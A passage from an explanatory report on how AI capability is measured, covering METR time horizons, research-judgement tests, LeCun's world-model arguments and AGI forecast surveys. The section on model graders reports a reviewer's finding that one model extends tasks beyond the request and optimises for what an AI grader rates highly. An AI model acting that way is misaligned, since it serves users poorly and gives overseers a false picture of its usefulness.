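| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks also cut the score of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had completion times measured from people, and METR estimated the rest. The trend is still more reliable than any single model's score, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours and a twofold error in one model's horizon changes the slope very little.

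The uncertainty is wide for the strongest models. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from five to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate from about 14 hours to eight or 20. Longer tasks would help, but timing a programmer on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs.

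A second problem is that METR's tasks differ from real ones in ways that adding more of them would not fix. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of these differences. A computer can score all of the tasks, which leaves less room for judgement. None involves working with or against other agents, few involve scarce resources, and few penalise a mistake severely. The benchmark still provides some evidence about the automation of knowledge work, because software is a large field of knowledge work and the tasks resemble parts of it, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it shows almost nothing. But automatic scoring probably does make the models look more capable than they are. METR explains in its notes that anything a computer can grade can also become training material, so an evaluator who wants a fair test has to build more realistic tasks than the developers have,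 which is difficult.

In an early study by METR, AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review (METR, 2025). The projects often could not use even working code as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality (METR describes the study on LessWrong). Because the study covered only 18 tasks and used models from early 2025, it is better evidence that this kind of error happens than of how common it is now.

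### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest revision, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to address both problems. The exponential trend continued on automatically scored tasks. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months, which matches METR's January estimate for models since 2023 and is much shorter than the seven months in the original study.

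The results were worse on two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR has used a similar task, a set of conceptual arguments with human ratings, in its safety testing, including its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

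Models have made some progress despite the poor results. A year earlier, METR had judged models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This suggests that models are improving at such work from a lower starting point, though a few grades from METR's own staff aren't enough to measure how quickly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models struggled.

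Philosophical ratings raise a further problem because when a model disagrees with the people who rated an argument, either could be wrong. A mathematical answer can be shown to be correct even if experts disagree with it, but here the experts' opinion is the answer key, so a model that became better than the raters would begin to lose marks. At models' present level, this is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall, but it limits how far such tests can measure progress.

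### Judging which research is worth doing

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, a kind of judgement that researchers routinely make. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored close to chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

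With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so noise could explain the apparent decline from the older model to the newer ones, but not the gap between 60% and 77%. People also disagreed with the experts' choices on nearly a quarter of pairs, so no test of this kind has a perfectly reliable answer key. Even so, Astra's result is striking for a model with such a high general score, and it counts against the idea that judgement improves automatically with problem-solving.

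Some tasks need good ideas even though a computer can score the outcome. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. Human contributors need roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1%, and spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

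Checking an idea on this task means paying for training runs and separating a tiny gain from chance, so the task is much less suited to reinforcement learning than a mathematics problem. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle be used, but found many of them unoriginal. The models also started from one of the fastest existing versions, after most of the easy improvements had been made. This test suggests that the division between checkable and uncheckable work depends partly on how much time and computing power checking takes. A research idea that takes a month and a large computer to test has an objective result, but a model can't practise on it millions of times.

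### Replacing the checker with another model

Developers can train models on open-ended work, such as essays or research plans, by having a second model grade it, often against a list of criteria, and using the grade as the score. A reader who commented on METR's study of the 18 software tasks argued that such graders had largely solved the problem of scoring this work, and cited the polished Olympiad proofs that Google DeepMind's model wrote in 2025. The proofs do show better presentation, but mathematicians can agree on what makes a proof correct and fairly well on what makes it clear. It is less certain that a grader can recognise a promising research direction, because the leading models choose so poorly between proposals.

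A model trained this way may also learn to produce what the grader scores highly instead of what the user needs. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, often extends a task beyond the request, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, supported by mostly negative feedback from other users, and OpenAI has not confirmed the cause. Sam Altman conceded that the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with.

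If the diagnosis is right, more training against imperfect graders could widen the gap between test results and usefulness, while better graders would narrow it. Organisations that manage by targets face a similar difficulty, but they still get useful work done, usually because someone who knows the work also checks the result.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects that clients had already paid for, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. The agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

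In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Failed attempts included damaged files, incomplete work and drawings that didn't match one another. The figure shows how far agents lagged on real projects when models were already winning Olympiad medals, but it predates the strongest models of late 2026 and doesn't measure what agents can do now.

The index also combines several weaknesses in one score. Many of the projects involve images, video or three-dimensional models, and AI systems are known to be weak at vision. A single bad defect can also ruin an otherwise good project. A low score could therefore come from poor vision and trouble using design software as much as from poor judgement. The cause makes no difference to an employer, because the client rejects the work either way, but it matters for forecasting, since better vision might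 raise the score quickly without any new kind of reasoning.

### Naam's evidence from inside the companies

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI with results from METR's benchmark. Naam estimates that AI can complete real tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The corresponding estimates based on the benchmark are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

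Part of that gap comes from Naam's method. He compared the companies' figures with horizons he estimated from the models' general capability scores, not with METR measurements of the same models. His rule of thumb was that the horizon doubles with every five points, so any error in that rule affects the comparison. METR also times skilled programmers who are new to a task, whereas a company estimates how long its own specialists would take, and Naam accepts that specialists might be up to ten times as fast. If they were ten times as fast, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. That is about two doublings, or less than a year of progress at recent rates.

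Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) helps to test this because it gives estimated success rates for the company's agents on research tasks of two lengths. The last two rows below apply METR's type of curve to those rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
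| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The calculation treats each group of tasks as having one typical length, 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other. It is rough, because only two points determine each curve and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but the October result agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, equivalent to doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This explains how Naam and OpenAI can describe the same period so differently.

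Agents have therefore become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Short tasks at a company often fail because the request is unclear, the agent doesn't know something that everyone on the team knows, or a tool breaks. METR designed its tasks to leave out most of these problems. More practice on clean, self-contained tasks may not help much with them, but better access to a company's records might.

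A good reply to Naam is that researchers give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve, including short tasks they would previously have done themselves. Measured success can then stay flat while the agents get better. Spending gives some support for this reading. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. These researchers work for a company that sells the agents and pay nothing to use them, so the survey is better evidence of enthusiasm than of value. Still, their answer would be odd if they could trust the agents only with 16-minute tasks. A model that succeeds half the time on a three-hour task can save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot.

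### How far the gains have carried over

Gains carry over furthest from the training tasks in fields where a computer can check the work. According to METR's notes, models' time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because of poor perception. Yet a program could often verify the results of that work too. An automatic check is therefore not enough to make models good at a task, and some apparent failures of judgement in open-ended work may be failures to see or obtain information.

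OpenAI's results by type of work suggest the same. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. They did worst on the coding tasks even though programming is the field in which models have had the most practice. Success seems to depend heavily on how much an agent has to know about its surroundings and how many things can go wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains in coding, mathematics and long professional tasks, but describes the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers.

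These results show real transfer. In seven months, agents at OpenAI doubled their success on two-to-four-hour research tasks that weren't written as a benchmark. The results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are further evidence. But the games have fixed rules, and the research tasks came from people who had already decided what needed doing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that finding also applied only to well-specified tasks.

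There is much less evidence that these gains carry over to choosing the task. It consists mainly of the improved grades for designing evaluations, and the results on research proposals suggest the opposite. Judgement may be improving as coding did, but a year or two later, or it may depend on slow feedback from the world that no amount of practice with automatic scoring can replace. The next few model generations should help distinguish these explanations, because under the first, scores on tests such as TASTE should soon rise well above chance and the 80% horizon inside companies should start to lengthen along with the 50% one.

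## Why do some researchers place current systems below a cat?

Feedback from the physical world is slow and messy, and no automatic checker supplies it, but animals cope with it very well. In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win Olympiad medals but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He usually compares AI with a cat. In a September talk to computer-vision researchers, published in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he described cats that reach the top of a tall cupboard by bouncing off the wall and the furniture. He said engineers can build a robot physically capable of this but can't make it smart enough to do it on its own.

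Tasks that are easy for people and animals are hard for computers, and vice versa, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Over the years, LeCun has given four arguments, of varying strength, that the problem lies in the language-model approach itself.

### Bytes read and bytes seen

The first argument compares the text used to train a language model with what a small child sees. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, in the first four years. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total, each carrying roughly one byte a second, so the child takes in about 115 terabytes. At three bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens of text come to 90 terabytes, which a person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through. LeCun uses a lower figure of 20 trillion tokens, equivalent to 60 terabytes, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*.

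The figures have changed a good deal since LeCun presented them at Harvard in 2024:

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total vision by age four | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Child's data relative to the model's | 58 times | 1.3 times |

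By LeCun's 2024 figures, a child took in more data than the model within 300 waking hours. By the new figures, this takes about 12,500 waking hours, or just over three years. Most of the change comes from a tenfold cut in the estimated data rate of a single nerve fibre, so the child's narrow lead should not carry much weight.

Measuring the data in bytes is a bigger problem than any error in the estimate, because both the text and the visual data contain a lot of repetition. A model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.92 needs only about 2.8 bits to encode a token that takes 24 bits to store, so it could compress the text to roughly a ninth of its size. A similar figure for vision is much harder to get, but a bedroom wall looks the same from one second to the next. According to The Next Web, LeCun's answer is that video is redundant but dense with information about how the world works. That is a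 fair point, since a learner needs regularities to learn from, but it means that the number of bytes is no longer what matters.

Counting words instead of bytes reverses the result. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child who heard 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, would have heard 105 million by the age of four, and considers that figure far too high. The model has read about 190,000 times as many. The child learns from much less data on this measure, so the comparison still reflects poorly on language models, but for a different reason.

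Children who are blind from birth learn to talk, reason and find their way around, although touch and hearing carry far less data than sight. The argument fits the cat even less well than the child. If a six-month-old kitten has been awake for 12 hours a day and its optic nerves carry as much data as a child's, it has taken in 16 terabytes, about a sixth of the model's text, yet it can already stalk, climb and jump. Either the kitten learns much more from each byte or evolution supplied much of the skill in advance. More video wouldn't give a model either advantage.

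LeCun's own research shows the same difficulty. V-JEPA 2, a video model that his team at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video, according to Language Log. That is over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet nobody thinks the model understands the world better than a four-year-old. This difficulty doesn't affect the narrower claim that text alone omits things a physically competent system needs to know. Most researchers would probably accept that claim, and developers already train many of their models on images and sound as well.

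### Counting connections

The second argument compares the size of models and brains. LeCun said in early 2024 that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion synapses. GPT-4 reportedly combined eight networks of 220 billion parameters, for a total of 1.76 trillion. "So maybe we are at the size of a cat," he said. Because the model could not do what a cat does, he concluded that something conceptually big must be missing.

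Liberman's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), which quotes the interview, objects that a synapse and the branching cells it joins are far more complicated than one parameter. Nobody knows how much of that complexity matters, but if one synapse were equivalent to a thousand parameters, GPT-4 would match fewer than a million of the cat's neurons, about as many as a honeybee has. A believer in scaling could then say that the models are still too small.

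Some commenters on Liberman's post countered that a language model has more capacity to spare for thinking than the raw count suggests, because much of a cat's brain handles sight, hearing, balance and muscles, while a model has no heartbeat or legs to control. Large models also tend to use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and it is unclear what the equivalent fraction would be for a cat.

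Recent work by LeCun also undermines the comparison. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by LeCun and his frequent collaborator Randall Balestriero. They report that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times as large. If so, LeCun is right that size doesn't guarantee understanding. But if size can mislead by a factor of 660 between two artificial networks, nobody can infer from it what a network as large as a cat's brain ought to be able to do.

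### Errors that multiply

A language model writes one token at a time and then treats what it has written as given. In the Harvard slides, LeCun supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. For an answer n tokens long,

P(correct) = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

The same arithmetic applies to long proofs, which one false step can ruin. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal error, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 90% of the time, but an answer of 100,000 tokens is correct only about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun called such models "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

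The algebra is correct, but it assumes that no mistake can ever be undone. That assumption suits an answer given in one go, but a model that reasons at length can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose it goes wrong on 1% of steps but, once it has gone wrong, has a 10% chance at each step of getting back on course. Its chance of being on course then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling toward zero as the text gets longer. Mistakes the model fails to notice remain a problem, but they do not inevitably grow with every token.

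METR's time horizons give the formula some support at the level of whole tasks. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success. If its chance of fatal failure were constant for each hour's worth of work, its horizon at 80% success would be about five hours, and METR measured four. Success therefore falls with task length roughly as LeCun described, but his argument missed that e can keep falling. GPT-4o's 50% horizon was five or six minutes, so the implied failure rate dropped by a factor of 160 to 190 in about two years.

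Whether that counts as a major redesign depends partly on the definition. LeCun told James Manyika of Google in an interview that systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best are no longer pure language models (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). If he is right about the label, the formula still holds for pure language models but no longer describes the systems people use for hard problems. In 2024 he also said these models are not good at reasoning, planning and mathematics. The 2026 slides leave out the formula and include Olympiad mathematics among the things AI can do.

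### Acting without predicting

The fourth argument is the most serious, and it is the one LeCun now relies on most. A person who wants to move a full glass imagines what will happen if they tilt it, using what LeCun calls a world model. Planning means searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is the one wanted. LeCun says that agents built on language models skip this step and go straight from situation to action. He said at Brown University that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

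He also complains in the interview by Manyika that a system that can't work out a new case can handle it only if its training included something similar. Companies pay experts to write model answers for the common questions, but there are always many rarer ones left over, and on those a model that seemed brilliant can miss something very basic.

One reply is that predicting tokens can produce a world model even if no one set out to build one. To predict each item in a long record that alternates between an agent's observations and its actions, a model has to learn which action usually follows a given observation and which observation follows a given action. The second is a world model by LeCun's own definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes this argument and suggests that sufficiently varied data may teach a mixture of such predictors. It also holds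 that training directly on records of actions and their results improves the predictions, which partly concedes LeCun's point, since ordinary text contains few such records.

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games served as a small world model of each game, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems can't model an unfamiliar environment. LeCun could answer that this is still a weak form of search. He agreed with Manyika that generating candidates and scoring them is a form of search, but called it very primitive because it takes place in words and symbols when it should be in a continuous, abstract space. Searching through symbols has been good enough for some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but it seems much less suited to deciding how hard to push off from a shelf.

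The two approaches may also work together. In *LaLa-World* (2026), a language model writes a sequence of actions in ordinary language, and a separate world model predicts where they lead and estimates how far that is from the goal. The language model then revises its plan. In the examples given, all in simulation, the estimated distance fell from round to round. If the method also works outside simulation, LeCun would be right about the missing part but wrong to tell young researchers not to work on language models.

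### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022 to address a problem with predicting video. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network that has to predict the next frame pixel by pixel makes the smallest average error by drawing a faint ball on each side, which never occurs in reality. The problem hardly arises with words, because a model can give each word in a finite vocabulary its own probability, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible frame.

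JEPA avoids the problem by not predicting pixels at all:

1. The developer takes a video clip and hides part of it, for example the last few seconds.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. An encoder turns the hidden part into a representation as well.
4. A second network, the predictor, estimates the second list from the first. If the model is meant for planning, the predictor also receives the action that took place in between.
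5. The training software adjusts the networks to shrink the difference between the estimate and the real list.

Because the networks only have to match lists of numbers, they can leave out whatever they can't predict. The representation of the ball could record that it has left the ridge but not which side it went down. The representation of a dropped bottle can include the fall and the splash without the position of each droplet.

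If the encoder gives the same list for every clip, the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and have two main ways to prevent it. In distillation, the targets come from a second copy of the encoder that changes only slowly. The other way is to reward representations that carry a lot of information. A recent version of this second method, called SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped spread in many directions, which a constant output can't have.

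To plan, the system encodes the current camera view and a picture of the goal. It then uses the predictor to search for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. LeCun's long-term vision is to stack such models in layers. In his example of a trip from an office at New York University to Paris, the top layer plans to reach the airport and the layer below works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

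Other companies use the term "world model" for different things. 雷峰网 distinguishes video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which may learn physics by imitating footage, from World Labs' explorable three-dimensional scenes and Nvidia's simulators for training robots. LeCun rejects all three as world models. He said in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that video generators rely on inventing plausible details.

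### The results so far

The most concrete demonstration uses robot arms. After training V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of video, the team gave it less than 62 hours of robot footage to teach it what actions do. The model then controlled arms in two laboratories it had never seen, using only pictures of the goal to pick up and place objects. The team collected no data in those laboratories and gave no rewards. Sixty-two hours is little data by the standards of the field, but picking up and placing objects is only a small part of what a cat, or a ten-year-old at a dinner table, can do.

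LeWorldModel, from 2026, has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single chip. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* reports that LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained vision models and can match or beat them, especially on simpler control tasks. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* describes VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that combines vision with language. VL-JEPA performed about as well as the best 2-billion-parameter rivals, which LeMagIT does not consider a feat in itself, but it needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

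In May 2026, David Klindt of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, LeCun and Balestriero proved that, under certain conditions, a JEPA with SIGReg recovers the variables underlying its input, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the variables must follow a bell-shaped distribution and the data must cover the possible states fairly evenly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the model recovered the joint angles almost perfectly (R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect) when the arm had moved evenly through its range. When the footage came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never rose above 0.5.

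That condition is strange for a theory modeled on animals. A cat seeks out food and warm places, so its experience resembles the second dataset much more than the first. The theorem does not cover whatever lets a cat learn from such lopsided data. In a companion paper, the same group stress-tested existing JEPA models and found them brittle.

Tests of the central idea have also had mixed results. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared video models whose representations had to be predictable, as in JEPA, with models whose representations only had to reconstruct the picture. Predictability helped on footage unlike the training material. On familiar footage, the effect was mixed for the smaller world model and negative for the larger one. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so they are weak evidence, but a defender of scaling would expect the advantage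 to shrink as models grow.

LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to develop the approach, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, from backers that include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT points out that the company had no product or research result of its own at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it will begin with fundamental research and can't be expected to have a product in three months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. LeCun has industrial uses in mind first, such as predicting a jet engine's behaviour from its thousand or more sensors.

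A billion dollars is a lot for a new company, but it is less than half a percent of what five technology giants spent on property and equipment in one recent quarter. The published JEPA models are small, so it is still unknown whether the approach improves with scale as reliably as language models have. LeCun has also combined the two approaches. *Semantic Tube Prediction*, which he wrote with Hai Huang and Balestriero, adds a JEPA-style term to the training of ordinary language models so that they learn more from the same data.

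### Squirrels and ghosts

Richard Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", the classic defence of computation over human knowledge, but he does not side with the language-model companies. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on top. He objects that a language model learns what people have said and done, not what happens when it does something itself. In his view, it has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens there counts as success or failure, and it does not keep learning when something unexpected happens.

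This resembles LeCun's view, but he and Sutton disagree about the remedy. Sutton wants agents that learn from rewards throughout their lives. In his slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, and to fall back on reinforcement learning only when the plan doesn't produce the predicted result. He also thinks infants learn a great deal by watching, since they can hardly grasp objects for the first three months.

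Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code answers part of Sutton's objection, because the model acts and finds out whether it succeeded. But this training usually stops when the developer releases the model. After that, its parameters stay fixed, though it can still adapt within a conversation or by keeping notes. How much that matters depends on how far notes can replace learning. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, notes replaced much of that learning over a period of hours.

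Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, drew a different conclusion from the same interview. In a 2025 essay he called language models ghosts, distilled from documents people have written, and contrasted them with animals. He doubts that animals are the blank learners Sutton seems to admire. A newborn zebra runs within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error, so most of that ability must have come from evolution. Pretraining on text is a crude substitute for that inheritance. Karpathy leaves open whether ghosts will become more like animals or stay as different from them as aeroplanes are from birds.

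His point about evolution also weakens the claim that a cat learns far more efficiently than a machine. A fair comparison would include the hundreds of millions of years in which the nervous systems of the cat's ancestors adapted to gravity, obstacles and prey. Robots still lack that inheritance, so his point does not help anyone who needs a working robot next year.

### Testing for animal skills

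Tests designed for animals make arguments about cats easier to settle. The Animal-AI environment is a simulated arena in which an agent looks for food among walls, ramps and tunnels, in tasks copied from laboratory experiments on animals. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf et al., 2024) tested leading multimodal models in this arena without special training. The tasks involved judging distances, keeping track of food that had gone out of sight and using simple tools. The models completed some of the tasks, but children did better.

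Those models are now more than two years old, so the result is dated. The set-up may also have held them back, because they had to turn pictures into words and then steer by writing commands. The ARC-AGI-3 games are the nearest recent equivalent, since they also put a player in an unknown place without instructions, and GPT-6 Astra beat the median person at them. However, those games advance one turn at a time on a coloured grid, where nothing slips, rolls or has weight.

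A second kind of test comes from research on babies. LeCun tells Manyika that infants of about eight months throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall, and that a helium balloon then fascinates them because it doesn't fall. Researchers can look for a similar response in a network by showing it a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen, and checking which produces the larger prediction error.

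In 2025, Garrido and colleagues, a Meta team that included LeCun, tested models on pairs of possible and impossible clips. V-JEPA, an earlier version of the video model, usually had a higher prediction error on the impossible clip. Networks that predicted pixels did barely better than chance, and so did multimodal language models when asked which clip was impossible. These comparisons are the best evidence that LeCun's choice of architecture matters. However, even a V-JEPA trained on only about a week of video beat chance, which counts against his argument from bytes, since a week is about 1% of a four-year-old's waking hours.

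The success did not extend to IntPhys 2, a harder set of clips with more complicated scenes that Meta researchers released later in 2025. People were almost perfect on it, but most of the models the researchers tried were close to guessing. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at other things, so they might now do better on these clips too. But HumanSightBench still found weaknesses in 2026 on simple perception, which any test of physical understanding depends on.

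Robots are the most direct test of the claim, and they have begun to do paid work. Gemini Robotics 2.5, from Google DeepMind, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, if failures are independent, the robot sorts 20 parts in a row without a mistake 44% of the time. This is a real achievement outside the laboratory, but the same kinds of part arrive at the same place all day, whereas a cat can deal with a kitchen it has never been in.

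Driving shows the same gap between skill and learning. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but LeCun criticizes how AI learned to drive. A teenager needs around 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of recordings from cars and still, he says, rely on a good deal of hand engineering in the most capable vehicles. Even including the previous 17 years of moving about in the world, the teenager's total is a tiny fraction of what the companies have.

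### One ladder or different profiles?

LeCun wrote in 2023 that AI would have to match cats and dogs before it could match humans. This treats intelligence as a ladder, with each rung reachable only from the ones below it. Children develop in roughly this way. They grasp in their first months that a hidden object still exists, learn at around nine months that unsupported things fall, and do algebra much later.

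Language models have not followed that order. In 2026 they proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but LeCun still hasn't found one that can clear a table. The claim that cat-level skill must come first is true by definition if "human level" means everything a person can do, including housework, but wrong if the term means the hardest intellectual work.

His other views also fit poorly with ranking intelligence on a single scale. He dislikes the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, shaped by what was useful to one species. If so, a cat's intelligence must be specialised too, and there is no obvious way to rank intelligences specialised for different things. In the September talk he proposed two better measures, how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can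 learn quickly. On the first, a cat is far ahead of GPT-6 Astra in an unfamiliar room but far behind it in an unfamiliar puzzle game. The second is harder to apply because nobody has a list of all tasks, but a cat's range is not wide.

"Below a cat" is therefore best understood as a claim about bodies, space and movement, where it is still broadly true. It would no longer hold if a household robot could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and clear the table on the first attempt, the test LeCun has repeatedly proposed. Until then, the comparison is a good reason to doubt forecasts about domestic robots, but it gives little reason to doubt what models can do through a keyboard, because a cat has no comparable skills there.

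## What is forecast for the next ten years, and how have past forecasts done?

Most recent forecasts of general intelligence cover only work done on a computer, which excludes physical tasks such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even with this limit, the dates by which forecasters give a 50% chance of reaching it range from 2028 to 2050. Some forecasters survey large numbers of people, while others extend a measured trend.

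### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when labour would be fully automated, defined as "when all occupations are fully automatable". Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

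A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so a 69-year gap between the answers is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. People in the second group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem further off. Wording also affected answers to the first question. Researchers who were given a probability and chose a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were given a year and chose a probability put it 34 years away. The combined date had also moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, after moving only one year in the previous six years. The answers look more like impressions than calculations, so 2047 shouldn't carry much weight.

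A later survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked whether "scaling up" current approaches could lead to AGI. 76% of respondents called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the number of respondents as 475.

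Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun. The result supports his claim that scaling alone won't be enough, but as reported it includes no date, so someone who expected new methods to produce AGI by 2030 could consistently have answered "very unlikely". A chapter on robots in AAAI (2025) reports no intrinsic obstacle so far to machines with bodies performing at human level. Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems because their perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

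### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

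The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but the experts put a 20% chance on it not doing so. Including that chance lowers their overall estimate to about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and moves even odds to the late 2050s. This implies a chance of less than one in five within the next ten years, though the calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

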